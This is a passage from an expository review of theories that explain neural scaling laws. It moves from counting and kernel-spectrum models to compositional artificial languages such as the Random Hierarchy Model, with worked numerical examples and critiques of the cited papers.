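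In this regime, N has to grow in proportion to the vocabulary to remove the same share of the error. With OpenWebText's figures, the bottleneck equation gives a width of about 2,100 to remove half of the removable error and about 13,000, roughly six times as much, to remove three quarters. These widths are partly due to the random lists, which place "Tuesday" no closer to "Wednesday" than to "granite". A network that learns its own representations can put similar words close together, so what it learns about one also improves its predictions for the other.

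### Board games

These theories are hard to test on text because nobody can change the exponent of English, but games are more flexible. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) counted how often each board position occurred in games played by AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself. In Connect Four and Pentago, the frequencies followed Zipf's law with exponents of 0.8 to 1.0, so a is between -0.2 and 0.

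The curve comes from the branching of the game, by the same arithmetic as for the monkey's typewriter. Every game begins with the same empty board, Connect Four then offers seven first moves, and each further move splits the games among more positions. Random play gives a similar curve, so human taste is not needed to explain it.

Neumann and Gros then varied the temperature, a setting that controls how often the program departs from the move it rates highest. Lowering it steepened the tail of the position frequencies, and the exponent relating playing strength to network size changed too. They consider the link causal, because the quality of the program's moves stayed the same over the range that mattered. But the relation isn't the linear one that the quantization model predicts. At the lowest temperatures, a few popular lines of play also made up 75% to 90% of all positions, which makes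 the influence of the tail hard to judge. And they changed the temperature only after training, so the experiment altered the positions the networks had to play but not what they had learned.

A second finding, which bears more directly on the order of learning, is that the network's predictions were best for the most frequent positions and got worse as positions became rarer. The most frequent positions come early in the game, and they are also the hardest to solve by conventional search because so much of the game is still to come. If difficulty decided what a network learns, the network should have done worst on these positions. The decline was smooth, whereas the quantization model in its simple form would give a sharp step between learned and unlearned positions. Neumann and Gros think the decline is smooth because positions are not independent skills.

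Learning the most frequent positions best can make a network play worse. In Oware and checkers, many games converge on a small set of endings, so late positions of little strategic importance are among the most common. Beyond a certain size, larger networks got better at these endings but worse at the important early positions, and their playing strength fell. Neumann and Gros also cite a chess experiment in which networks trained on evenly sampled positions solved puzzles better than networks trained on positions at their natural frequencies. Engineers can therefore partly offset a heavy tail in the raw data by showing a model rare cases more often.

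### The learning times of single tokens

In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (June 2026) extended the search for separate learning events to modern language models. They trained models of 290 million to 6 billion parameters in more than 110 runs, on up to 300 billion tokens, and recorded the loss on each token of a fixed set of texts. They counted the same word in two sentences as two tokens.

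Most of the improvement on a token typically came in a single drop in loss between two plateaus, at about the same time in runs with different random seeds. Wang and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to each token's loss and called the middle of the drop its learning time. The drops had similar shapes wherever they occurred, while the learning times had a heavy tail, with many tokens learned early and fewer and fewer later. Combining the average shape of a drop with the distribution of learning times reproduced the slope of the overall loss curve, whether loss was plotted against training steps, amount of data or model size.

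By the same calculation, if all tokens were equally difficult and so had the same learning time, the overall loss would follow the shape of a single token's curve, a plateau and then one drop, rather than a power law. Wang and colleagues checked the method on artificial data whose spread of difficulty they could control before applying it to real text.

Their results are much better evidence for stepwise learning than the Pythia curves were, although fitting one S-shaped curve per token is bound to emphasise the largest drop. They are weaker evidence for counting, because if a loss curve is the sum of many similar drops, its slope must reflect when those drops occur, whatever the cause. A token may be learned late because its pattern is rare, or because the pattern builds on others that the model has to learn first. Wang and colleagues attribute the heavy tail of learning times to the hierarchical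 and compositional structure of language.

Wang and colleagues used the learning times to give more weight to texts whose tokens the model was about to learn, which made the validation loss fall 11% faster.

### Cutting off the tail

A more direct test is to remove the rare items from the training data. *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) studied this because text written by AI systems, which contains fewer rare items than human text, is a growing share of what later models learn from. Rare items are lost partly because the systems usually favour likely words, and partly because a model trained on P examples has rarely seen anything less common than one in P.

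"A Tale of Tails" analyses Hutter's memoriser when its training data contain only the k most common items but its test data contain all of them. The error is then roughly P^(-a/(1+a)) + k^-a, where P is the number of training examples, so more data shrink only the first term. Learning stalls at about k^(1+a) examples, when the learner has seen nearly all of the k items. With a = 0.5 and k = 10,000, it stalls at about a million examples, and the error stays near 0.8%, which is the missing items' share of the test data.

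Removing the rare items from the training data but not from the test puts a hard ceiling on performance, whereas keeping them in both only makes progress slow. If they were removed from both, the learner would face a finite list of items, and its error would eventually fall exponentially.

Even a little human data removes the ceiling. If a share π of the training examples is human data from the full distribution, the error starts falling again after about k^(1+a)/π examples. In the same example, with 10% human data, the stall ends after around 10 million examples. The effect is clearest for questions with a single right answer and weaker where the outcome is partly random.

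Dohmatob and colleagues report that experiments with Meta's language model Llama 2 matched their predictions. They also trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to find greatest common divisors. When trained on correct examples, it learned new divisors in bursts. When trained on answers generated by an earlier network, its improvement tapered off and it never learned some of the divisors.

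### When one item teaches nothing about another

All the slow curves in counting theories depend on the assumption that seeing one item teaches nothing about another. This assumption is reasonable for arbitrary facts, since knowing the capital of France doesn't help you name the capital of Chad. If counting theories hold for anything in a language model, they should hold for its recall of rare facts.

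Most skills are less isolated. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that quanta may form a hierarchy in which some depend on others, and *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticises the quantization hypothesis for leaving these dependencies largely unexplored. Dependencies could speed up learning or slow it down. Shared parts let a learner master rare cases without having seen them, but a common skill may come late if it requires a rare one. Counting could still apply to skills built from shared parts, because the frequencies of the rules for combining those parts may follow Zipf's law.

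Hutter considered a compromise in which the learner treats similar inputs alike. The possible inputs can then be divided into cells, and one example from a cell is enough to learn the rest of it. If the cells are fixed in advance, the theory still applies, with cells in place of items. But a good learner would probably redraw the cells as its data grow, and Hutter expects this to change the exponent. A learner that found ever larger cells would improve faster than one would predict from the frequencies of the individual items.

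Euclid's algorithm can find every greatest common divisor. It repeatedly replaces the larger of two numbers by its remainder on division by the smaller, until the remainder is zero. It works for a divisor of 7,919 as well as for 2, so a program that has learned it needs no examples of rare divisors. The transformer evidently hadn't found such a general method, since it learned divisors in bursts. The frequencies of the divisors slowed the transformer, but the same frequencies don't slow a program that uses the algorithm.

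## Kernel theories, in which the spectrum sets the learning curve

Kernel theories drop the assumption, made in counting theories, that an example teaches the learner about only one item. The learner judges a new input by its similarity to the training examples, so each example also helps with inputs that resemble it. But the measure of similarity stays fixed during training, which is why theorists can calculate the learning curve.

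### How kernel regression works

A kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs are. The Gaussian kernel, for example, gives 1 for two identical photographs and a number closer to 0 the more their pixels differ. Kernel regression predicts the answer for a new input by multiplying the input's similarity to each training example by that example's weight and adding up the results. Training finds weights that give the right answers on the training examples.

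Suppose we take a few temperature readings during a day and want to estimate the temperature at other times. Kernel regression puts a smooth bump at the time of each reading and adjusts the heights of the bumps until their sum passes through every reading.

We can also describe the fitted curve as a sum of waves, some slow (one cycle a day) and some fast. Each wave has a number called an eigenvalue, and the wave's penalty is its squared size divided by its eigenvalue. Many curves pass through all the readings, and kernel regression picks the one with the lowest total penalty. If a slow wave has an eigenvalue of 1 and a fast one has 0.01, the fast wave's penalty is 100 times as large at the same size.

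With P readings, the learner has P equations and can work out about P unknowns. It uses the slow waves first because the kernel penalizes them least. From 24 hourly readings it can recover roughly the 24 slowest waves, but not the faster ones. For example, a ripple with exactly 24 cycles a day has the same height at every reading, so the learner can't detect it.

Kernels for photographs work the same way, with more complicated patterns in place of waves. These patterns are the kernel's directions, and its eigenvalues, listed from largest to smallest, are its spectrum. For the simplest kernel, which multiplies two pictures pixel by pixel, the spectrum is the image spectrum described earlier. Other kernels also respond to combinations of pixels, so they have many more directions than a picture has pixels.

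The theory is relevant to neural networks because a very wide network, set up in a certain way, hardly changes its internal features during training. Its predictions then match those of kernel regression with the neural tangent kernel.

### What is left after P examples

The target is the function that gives the right answer for every input. It is a sum of patterns, one for each direction, and its power in direction k is the squared size of pattern k. Spigler, Geiger and Wyart (2019), in *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods*, argue that a kernel method trained on P examples learns roughly the first P directions and none of the later ones, so its error is the target's total power in those later directions.

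Two exponents describe the problem. The eigenvalues fall as k^-(1+a), where a is the tail exponent of the spectrum. The target's power falls as k^-(1+t), where t measures how far the target extends into the tail. Summing the target's power over all directions beyond the P-th gives an error proportional to P^-t.

Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, derived a more complete formula. If the labels contain no noise and the learner fits them exactly,

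error(P) ∝ P^-min(t, 2(1+a))

The spectrum therefore sets the order in which the learner learns the directions and caps the exponent at 2(1+a). The cap matters only for targets with very little power in the tail. For all other targets, the exponent is t, regardless of a.

Spigler and colleagues tested the idea on two standard collections of small images. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the task was to tell odd digits from even ones. For CIFAR10, a set of photographs of ten kinds of object, the task was to separate two groups of five kinds. The measured exponents were about 0.4 for MNIST and 0.1 for CIFAR10. By adding up the target's power beyond direction P, they predicted exponents of 0.36 and 0.07.

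They regard this as good agreement. It is for MNIST, where halving the error takes 6 times the data by measurement and 7 times by prediction. For CIFAR10, the same small difference in exponent gives factors of about 1,000 and 20,000. A more convincing result is that the Gaussian and Laplace kernels gave practically the same exponents. The Gaussian kernel's eigenvalues fall much faster for fine patterns, so the exponents should have differed if that rate of fall set the learning curve.

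### One spectrum, two targets

A collection of photographs has one spectrum, but different questions about the photographs can depend on different parts of it. Telling whether the top of a picture is brighter than the bottom depends on coarse patterns, which come first in the spectrum, while telling whether a piece of cloth is woven or knitted depends on fine patterns, which come later.

For example, suppose the eigenvalues fall as 1/k², so a = 1. One target has power proportional to 1/k³ (t = 2), most of it in the leading directions. The other has power proportional to 1/k^1.2 (t = 0.2), much of it in the tail. The table gives the share of each target's power beyond the first P directions, which is roughly the learner's remaining error.

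| Training examples | Leading target, t = 2 | Tail target, t = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4% | 56% |
| 100 | 0.004% | 36% |
| 10,000 | 0.0000004% | 14% |
| Data needed to halve the error | 1.4 times as much | 32 times as much |

The inputs, kernel and spectrum are identical in both columns, so we could not predict the learning curve from the spectrum alone. Step 2 of the argument holds in a kernel method only if the function we want to learn extends far into the tail, and a heavy tail in the data does not guarantee this.

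For some tasks the two do go together. In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) derive an error proportional to P^-a, where a depends only on the spectrum. They assume that the target gives every feature of the data a random weight of the same typical size. The target's power in each direction is then proportional to the data's variance there, so t = a. This assumption is reasonable for a task in which every detail counts in proportion to its variance, such as reproducing a whole picture, but less so for naming the object in it.

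Bahri and colleagues also found that merging the classes of an image task into larger groups left the exponent unchanged, whereas using different images or adding noise to the images changed it substantially. This suggests that the exponent depends more on the inputs than on the target. But the merged classes still describe the object in the picture, and probably depend on much the same patterns as the original classes. The experiment does not compare targets as different as the two in the table.

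### Noisy labels and the "redundancy" formula

Real labels contain mistakes, and a learner that fits every label exactly also fits the mistakes. Cui, Loureiro and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization Error Rates in Kernel Regression*, show that its error eventually stops falling. The usual remedy is regularisation, a penalty on costly patterns that makes the learner ignore directions with small eigenvalues. A strong penalty leaves few directions, and a weak one lets in more noise. The best compromise follows from three steps:

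1. If the learner keeps n directions, the ones it ignores contribute an error proportional to n^-t.
2. Noise adds a similar amount of error in each direction kept. This amount shrinks as 1/P, so the total is proportional to n/P.
3. The sum is smallest when the two parts are about equal. This happens at n ≈ P^(1/(1+t)), which gives an error proportional to P^(-t/(1+t)).

Without noise, the exponent was t, so noise doubles the factor by which the data must grow to halve the error. This factor rises from 1.4 to 2.8 for the leading target and from 32 to 64 for the tail target. The new exponent, t/(1+t), has the same form as a/(1+a) in the counting theories, but here the cause is noise.

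*Optimal Rates for Regularized Least-Squares Algorithm*, by Caponnetto and De Vito, gives the classic proof of this rate. It also proves that no learner can guarantee a better exponent for all targets of the same class, though a specialised learner may still do better on some of them. *Fixing an error in Caponnetto and de Vito (2007)* (2017) corrects a step in the proof, and the main theorem still holds. The theorem covers only targets with t of at least 1 + a, for which the exponent is above 1/2. The MNIST and CIFAR10 tasks are much harder, with t between 0.07 and 0.4.

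Bi and Calhoun (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Redundancy Laws*, build on this theorem to argue that the spectrum explains scaling laws in general. Their formula for the exponent is

2s / (2s + 1/β)

Here the eigenvalues fall as k^-β, with β = 1 + a. This β is unrelated to the one in Hilberg's hypothesis. The smoothness s describes the target, whose size in direction k is the eigenvalue raised to the power s, multiplied by a number g_k. The squares of the g_k have a finite sum. A larger s puts less of the target's power in the tail. Bi and Calhoun print the eigenvalues as k^(-1/β), but the formula requires k^-β, as in Caponnetto and De Vito. They call 1/β the redundancy of the data and conclude that more redundant data, which have a flatter spectrum, slow learning down.

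This conclusion depends on holding s fixed while β changes. Since s measures the target relative to the eigenvalues, changing β at a fixed s also changes the target. If we let t = 2sβ describe how the target's power falls with rank, the formula becomes t/(1+t), which doesn't depend separately on the spectrum. For example, with β = 2 and s = 0.5, the exponent is 0.67. Squaring all the eigenvalues without changing the target raises β to 4 and lowers s to 0.25, but the exponent is still 0.67. A flatter spectrum goes with slower learning if the target flattens too, as in the model of Bahri and colleagues.

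Bi and Calhoun also combined two artificial kinds of data, one with β = 1.3 and the other with β = 2.5, and found that the slope of the learning curve matched the heavier tail. They extend the formula to transformers by assuming that the tail of the spectrum stays stable during training. They acknowledge that they have not checked the predictions on real datasets.

Cui and colleagues found that with noisy data, the learning curve starts with the noiseless exponent and bends to the slower one when the noiseless error has fallen to about the variance of the noise. If that variance is 0.01% of the target's, this takes about 100 examples for a target with t = 2, but about 10 billion for one with t = 0.4. With few examples, the errors caused by fitting noise are mostly in directions with little variance, where they do little harm. Extrapolating from an experiment that only covers the curve before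 the bend would therefore be too optimistic.

### Whitening

Whitening flattens the spectrum of images by dividing the data in each direction by its typical size. Multiplying by the same sizes restores the original images, so no information is lost and every question about the images has the same answer as before. If the spectrum were the obstacle to learning, whitening would be an easy way to remove it.

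Suppose a learner fits one weight per pixel to noiseless labels on pictures with 10,000 pixels. After whitening, all directions are equally easy to learn, and each example removes an equal part of the error. The share of the error left after P examples is 1 - P/10,000, which is 99% after 100 examples, 50% after 5,000, and zero after 10,000. The error therefore falls linearly with the number of examples, not as a power law.

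Whitening removes the tail of the spectrum altogether, but the learner still needs 10,000 examples to reach zero error, because 10,000 equations determine 10,000 weights. Before that point, whitening lowers the error if the answer depends on fine patterns, because the learner no longer fits coarse patterns first. For the same reason, it raises the error if the answer depends on coarse patterns.

Bi and Calhoun prove that the exponent stays the same under invertible changes of representation, provided there is a fixed limit on how much the change can stretch one direction relative to another. In their experiment, they rotated the features and rescaled them by factors from a fixed range, and the learning curves kept the same slope. Their theorem doesn't cover whitening, which has no such limit. In natural images, where the variance of direction k falls roughly as 1/k, whitening stretches direction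 100 by a factor of 10 relative to the first and direction 10,000 by a factor of 100, and the factor keeps growing without bound.

The exponent therefore depends on both the learner and the representation. The choice of kernel can matter as much as the treatment of the pixels. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) analyses the kernels of very wide convolutional networks, which process an image in small patches. If the target depends only on local patterns, these kernels adapt to the size of those patterns, and the number of pixels in the whole image no longer makes learning prohibitively slow.

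### Dimension, model size and bottlenecks

Spigler and colleagues note that if we assume only that similar inputs have similar answers, the best guaranteed learning-curve exponent is 1/d, where d is the number of input dimensions. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so halving the error at that rate would take 2^784 times the data.

Real images fill only a small part of the space of possible images. If points fill a space of d dimensions, halving the distance between neighbours takes 2^d times as many points. Spigler and colleagues measured how quickly the distance to the nearest neighbour shrinks as images are added, and found that MNIST behaves like a 15-dimensional space and CIFAR10 like a 35-dimensional one.

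Bahri and colleagues turn this into a second explanation of small exponents. A network that fits a smooth target well between neighbouring examples should have an exponent of at least about 4/d, which would be 0.27 for MNIST and 0.11 for CIFAR10. They confirmed the relation for networks that learned from the outputs of another network, but found it less clear for standard image datasets. A smooth kernel on a high-dimensional space automatically has a heavy-tailed spectrum. The tail then comes from the number of ways the inputs can vary, even if no input is especially rare.

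So far the model has been as large as necessary. Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, add a limit on its size. Their artificial data come from a large set of hidden features whose variances follow a power law. The learner sees the data through N random features, which never change, and fits one weight to each using P examples. Maloney and colleagues solved this model exactly for large N and P, using methods from physics, with three main results:

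- The power law in the data becomes a power law in the loss, as long as neither resource is in short supply. If the model is too small, more data stop helping, and the reverse.
- With suitable regularisation, it is best to increase N and P in equal proportion. Each further example then reveals about one more hidden feature, and the model needs one more parameter to store it.
- The power law ends when N or P exceeds the number of hidden features.

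Their simplest case, in which all directions have equal variance, produces no scaling law, as in the whitening example. They also stress the role of nonlinear features. A picture has only as many directions as pixels, but nonlinear features, such as products of pixels, extend the spectrum much further, so the power law continues in larger models. Nobody knows how many hidden features real text or images have, so we can't use the model to predict when the power law for language should end. Maloney and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to networks that learn their own features.

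When two resources limit a model, their exponents can differ greatly. Bahri and colleagues call an exponent resolution-limited if it depends on the data, as all those above do. They call it variance-limited if the resource is already plentiful and more of it only averages out random variation. The exponent is then 1 for any data and almost any network, so each doubling of the resource halves the excess loss above a plateau determined by the scarcer resource.

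*Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) emphasises that resolution-limited and variance-limited scaling occur together. At any moment, the bottleneck resource has a resolution-limited exponent and the others have variance-limited ones, so exponents can reveal which resource is scarce. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports exponents of about 1 for model size and 0.54 for data in the MIST family of chemistry models, and concludes that data are the main bottleneck. The exponent of 1 does not mean that larger models alone will keep halving the total loss.

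### When the features can change

The theory is reliable when the features are fixed. Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues found in *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets* (2021) that it reproduced learning curves on a range of realistic datasets, even when the features came from a trained neural network. The theory can't describe how the network learned those features.

Learning with fixed features can take far more examples than necessary. Inputs with d independent parts have roughly d^k/k! patterns that combine k parts at a time. Bordelon and colleagues showed in 2020 that common kernels treat all patterns with the same k alike, and begin to learn any of them only when the number of examples approaches the number of patterns. In the artificial tasks of Michaud and colleagues, the answer depended on three bits out of 100. There are 161,700 ways to choose three bits,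 so a kernel of this kind would need about that many examples. A learner that tested each choice against the data would need about 20, because every example rules out half of the wrong choices.

In *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024) asked whether learning features changes the learning curve's exponent or only its constant factor. Their solvable model starts with the features of a very wide network, which training can strengthen or weaken, and uses new examples at every step.

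First suppose the features stay fixed. Gradient descent, the usual training method, needs about 1/λ steps to learn a direction with eigenvalue λ. After T steps, it has learned the directions up to rank T^(1/(1+a)), so the error is proportional to T^-q, where q = t/(1+a). A target is hard if q is below 1 and easy if q is above 1. Most real datasets seem to be hard.

If the features can change, they grow stronger during training, which speeds up the learning of the remaining directions. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan calculate that for hard targets, T steps achieve as much as T^(2-χ) steps with fixed features, where χ is the new exponent. So χ = q(2 - χ), which gives χ = 2q/(1+q). For easy targets, the features stop growing stronger, and the exponent stays at q.

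| q | Exponent with fixed features | Exponent with feature learning | Steps needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 45 times as many instead of 1,024 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 2.8 times as many instead of 4 |
| 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.6 times as many in both cases |

The hardest targets gain the most, with an exponent that almost doubles. The tail target from the earlier example has q = 0.1, which puts it in the first row. Its exponent for model size remains 0.2, because the model can only reweight the features it started with. If we divide compute optimally between model size and steps, halving the error on this target takes about 1,450 times the compute instead of 33,000 times.

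These gains are in training time and compute, and don't show that feature learning needs fewer distinct examples. For the same target, kernel regression that fits all its examples exactly had an exponent of 0.2 in the number of examples, slightly better than the 0.18 here.

They tested the predictions on real networks in three settings. In the first, four-layer networks learned wavy functions on a circle, and q could be set by changing either the target or the network's activation function. The exponents matched the theory for both hard and easy targets. The second was an enlarged version of MNIST made with an image generator, where the prediction was also accurate. The third was CIFAR-5M, an enlarged version of CIFAR10. A convolutional network followed the predicted curve at first, but later improved faster than the theory allows.

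The last result suggests that real networks do more than strengthen or weaken their initial features. The model also differs from language models in its loss function and training method, but it shows that two learners with the same initial spectrum and the same target can have different exponents. We therefore cannot tell how fast a network's returns diminish from its spectrum before training, even if we also know the target.

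### Choosing the examples

Counting and kernel theories both assume that training examples are a random sample. Suppose we want to find the melting point of a substance, somewhere between 0 and 100 degrees, and each example shows whether it is solid or liquid at one temperature. A thousand random temperatures narrow the answer to a range of about 0.2 degrees, and halving that range takes about twice as many examples. If we instead choose each temperature in the middle of the remaining range, every example halves the range. Ten examples then narrow it to about 0.1 degrees, and the error falls exponentially with the number of examples rather than as a power law.

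In 2022, Ben Sorscher and colleagues applied a related idea to neural networks by pruning their training data, keeping only the most useful examples. Maloney and colleagues cite the result as an improvement in how error falls with data size, from a power law to an exponential.

Pruning reduces the number of examples used for training, but not the number that someone has to collect. In the melting example, the two readings closest to the melting point provide all the information in a thousand random readings, but someone has to take all thousand to find those two. Pruning can therefore save a lot of computation when data are plentiful, but it helps much less when data are scarce. It also requires a way to recognise useful examples, which is easy in the melting example but hard for web pages.

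More recent gains in language modelling have been smaller. Wang and colleagues got an 11% speed-up by reweighting their texts, which is useful but far from an exponential curve.

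## Layered data, in which composition sets the learning curve

Counting theories and kernel theories do not cover learners that discover reusable parts, as a pupil does when learning to carry digits. Physicists have studied such learners using artificial languages whose rules they know exactly. They found that composition can make an apparently hopeless task learnable, but can also make the learning curve follow a slow power law even when no rule in the language is rare.

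### The Random Hierarchy Model

Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, introduced the Random Hierarchy Model, a family of artificial languages in which every string of tokens grows from a label through several levels of rules. A very small one could have three labels (A, B, C), three hidden symbols (p, q, r) and three tokens (1, 2, 3), with these rules:

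| Symbol | First rule | Second rule |
|---|---|---|
| A | p q | r r |
| B | q p | p r |
| C | r q | q q |
| p | 1 2 | 3 3 |
| q | 2 1 | 1 3 |
| r | 2 2 | 3 1 |

To make a string with label A, we pick one of A's two rules at random, say p q. We then pick a rule for p, say 1 2, and one for q, say 1 3, which gives 1213. The learner gets the string and its label, but never the hidden symbols. No pair appears twice in the table, so anyone who knows the rules can work backwards from 12 and 13 to p and q, and from there to A.

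This language has a vocabulary of v = 3 symbols at each level, m = 2 rules per symbol and L = 2 levels. It contains only 24 strings, so a learner could memorise them all. With v = m = 10 and three levels, there are 100 million strings of eight tokens. With a fourth level, there are 10^16 strings of 16 tokens.

If there are as many labels as symbols, a deep network needs only about v·m^L examples to learn the task, which is 10,000 for three levels and 100,000 for four. Each additional level doubles the length of the strings but multiplies the data needed only by m.

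### How a deep network finds the parts

In the small language, 12 and 33 are synonyms, because both stand for p. A learner can discover this by counting. Strings that begin with 12 have label A half the time and B the other half, and so do strings that begin with 33. Strings that begin with 22 or 31 have label A or C, and those that begin with 21 or 13 have label B or C. The learner recovers p, q and r, without having seen them, by grouping pairs with the same statistics. It can then rewrite 1213 as p q, which is half as long, and repeat the procedure one level up.

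The number of examples depends on when these statistics become visible. For v = m = 10 and L = 3, the argument goes as follows:

1. A label can lead to the first pair of tokens in m^L = 1,000 ways, with one of ten rules chosen at each of three levels. These are spread over v·m = 100 possible pairs, so each pair gets about 10. Because the rules are random, the actual number varies from pair to pair by about √10, or 32%. This variation is the signal.
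2. There are 1,000 combinations of a label and a pair, so each occurs about P/1,000 times in P examples. The random error in such a count is about 1/√(P/1,000) of its size.
3. The error shrinks to 32% when each combination has occurred about 10 times. This happens at P = 10,000, which is v·m^L.

Cagnetta and colleagues trained convolutional networks on many such languages and measured how many training examples they needed to reduce the error to a tenth of that of random guessing. The formula predicted this number well. At the same point, swapping synonyms in the input stopped affecting the networks' internal representations, which suggests that they had found the hidden symbols.

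They then built languages in which every pair was equally common under every label, so counting pairs gave no information about the label. The networks' error stayed close to that of random guessing, in some cases even after training on more than 90% of all possible strings. Composition therefore speeds up learning only if the parts can be detected from simple statistics. Not every learner needs v·m^L examples, however. A clustering method that compares pairs across all labels at once needs about √v times fewer, or roughly 3,200 instead of 10,000 in this case.

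Kernel methods do badly because similar strings can have different labels. Changing the first token of 1213 gives 2213, which has label C instead of A, while 3321 has label A even though it differs from 1213 at every position. A fixed measure of similarity that compares tokens position by position gets both cases wrong. Two-layer networks, which are too shallow to build the hierarchy, needed a fixed share of all possible strings. If that share were 1%, they would need a million examples for strings of eight tokens and 10^14 for strings of 16. Deep networks did no better when set up so that their features hardly changed during training, as in kernel regression, so both depth and feature learning were necessary.

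The error on this task stays close to chance and then drops sharply at around v·m^L examples, so the learning curve is not a power law. As a rough check against real data, Cagnetta and colleagues estimated that CIFAR10, which has 10 classes, would take between 1,000 and 30,000 examples if it had three levels and 5 to 15 rules per symbol. They note that modern networks need about that many, but they assumed plausible numbers of levels and rules rather than measuring them.

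Favero extended the result to diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. The number of examples these models need to learn such grammars also grows only as a power of the data's length.

### When some rules are rare

The original model has composition but no heavy tail, because all of a symbol's rules are equally likely. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart, 2025) adds a heavy tail at one level of the language, where the k-th rule of each symbol has a probability proportional to k^-(1+a).

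A pair of tokens produced by a rare rule appears rarely, so detecting its statistics takes more examples. In classification, the learner needs about v·m^(L-1)/f examples to learn a rule that is used with probability f. It can label a string reliably only if it has learned all the rules that produced it. The table applies this to a two-level language with v = m = 100 and a = 1.

| Rules learned for each symbol | Examples needed | Error |
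|---|---|---|
| The most common one | 16,000 | 63% |
| The 10 most common | 1.6 million | 10% |
| The 20 most common | 6.5 million | 5% |
| All 100 | 160 million | 0% |

Between the second and third rows, quadrupling the data halves the error, as in Hutter's model of memorisation with a = 1. Both models have the same final exponent, a/(1+a), but the hierarchy adds a long early phase. A learner that saw the rules directly would need about 160 examples to learn the tenth most common rule, but here it needs v·m^(L-1) = 10,000 times as many because it has to infer the rules from labels two levels up.

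Experiments with three-layer convolutional networks agreed with the formula for several values of a and m. Dividing the number of examples by v·m^(L-1) made the curves for different values of m coincide. Moving the tail from the bottom level to the top made little difference.

This result supports step 2 of the argument better than the counting theories do, because nearly every string was new to the networks, so they could not have succeeded by memorising strings. The tail still slows them down because the rules are arbitrary, and the networks must learn each one separately. Knowing that p can become 12 gives no hint that it can also become 33. The result would not carry over to data in which rare rules follow from common ones, as the past tense of a rare regular verb follows from the usual ending.

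### Predicting the next token

Language models predict tokens rather than labels. *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired* (Cagnetta and Wyart, 2024) analyses a version of this task in which the learner predicts the last token of a string from all the others. The rules are again equally likely.

The last token is most strongly correlated with its neighbour, because both come from the same hidden symbol. More distant tokens are connected to it only through higher levels of the hierarchy, so their correlations with it are weaker. As the training set grows, the learner can detect weaker correlations and use more of the context. The table shows the theory's predictions for v = 32 and m = 8.

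| Levels recovered | Tokens of context used | Possible last tokens remaining, on average | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8.7 | 340 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.1 | 22,000 |
| 3 | 7 | 1.7 | 1.4 million |
| 4 | 15 | 1.4 | 90 million |

Learning each level takes m² = 64 times as much data as the one before, because the correlations weaken by a factor of 8 per level and detecting a signal 8 times weaker takes 64 times as many examples. Each level removes about three quarters of the possibilities that more context could still rule out, because the language uses only a quarter of all possible pairs (256 out of 1,024).

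The reducible loss therefore ends up falling by a factor of 4 for every 64-fold increase in data. This gives an exponent of log 4/log 64 = 1/3, so halving the reducible loss takes 8 times the data. If each rule produces s symbols instead of two, the general formula is

exponent = log(v^(s-1)/m) / (2 log m)

This is positive whenever the language leaves some combinations unused, since m is then smaller than v^(s-1). The 2024 paper and the 2025 paper on rare rules both print the fraction inside the logarithm upside down, so their formula, as printed, has the loss growing with more data. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula with the correct sign.

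So a power law can arise even in a language where all rules are equally common. The loss falls slowly because useful information is spread over increasingly long distances and the evidence for it becomes weaker.

Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart also added rare rules to this task, at the bottom level. The first step then follows the exponent a/(1+a), because the learner has to memorise pairs before it can recover any hidden symbols. At later steps, the rare rules take longer to learn than the common ones, which smooths the steps. The rare rules also change the loss floor. But each level still takes m² times as much data as the last, so the long-run exponent stays the same.

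In the main experiment, transformers learned a four-level language with v = 32 and m = 8. The distribution of the rules ranged from uniform to a single rule per symbol, and all the learning curves ended up roughly parallel to a line with a slope of 1/3. This is suggestive, but four levels provide only four steps, and the line was drawn to guide the eye rather than fitted to the data.

The conclusion also depends on having a short list of rules. The rarest of m rules takes m^(1+a) times as much data to learn as the most common. With 8 rules and a = 1, the factor is 64, as large as the gap between levels. With 100,000 rules and a = 0.77, the exponent measured for rare English words, the factor would be about 700 million. The "local detail" caused by rare rules could then cover the entire range of data in any experiment, even if the hierarchy determined the exponent in the very long run.

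### The same language, another exponent

The exponent depends on the network as well as the language. Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues compared transformers with convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position. When a convolutional network learns in one place that 12 and 33 are synonyms, it can apply this everywhere in the string. It can then detect correlations between the last token and the hidden symbols, which are stronger than those between the last token and other tokens.

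Each level then takes m times as much data instead of m², which doubles the exponent. For v = 32 and m = 8, the exponent rises from 1/3 to 2/3, and halving the reducible loss takes 2.8 times the data instead of 8. Experiments on several languages agreed with the prediction. Changing the transformer's training algorithm shifted its learning curve but didn't change the slope. Networks that processed the same local patches but used separate weights at each position at first improved like the convolutional networks, then slowed to the transformer's rate, so the shared weights probably caused the difference.

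These convolutional networks had an unusual advantage because their layers exactly matched the levels of the language. Nobody knows the equivalent design for English, where sentences have trees of many shapes. Still, the comparison shows that even a complete description of the data would not determine the exponent.

### From artificial languages to real text

We don't know the values of v, m and L for a real language, but the argument about next-token prediction needs only two measurements, and researchers can make both on ordinary text.

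In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta and colleagues derive the exponent of the learning curve from two others, γ and β. (This β is unrelated to the earlier ones.) The derivation has four steps:

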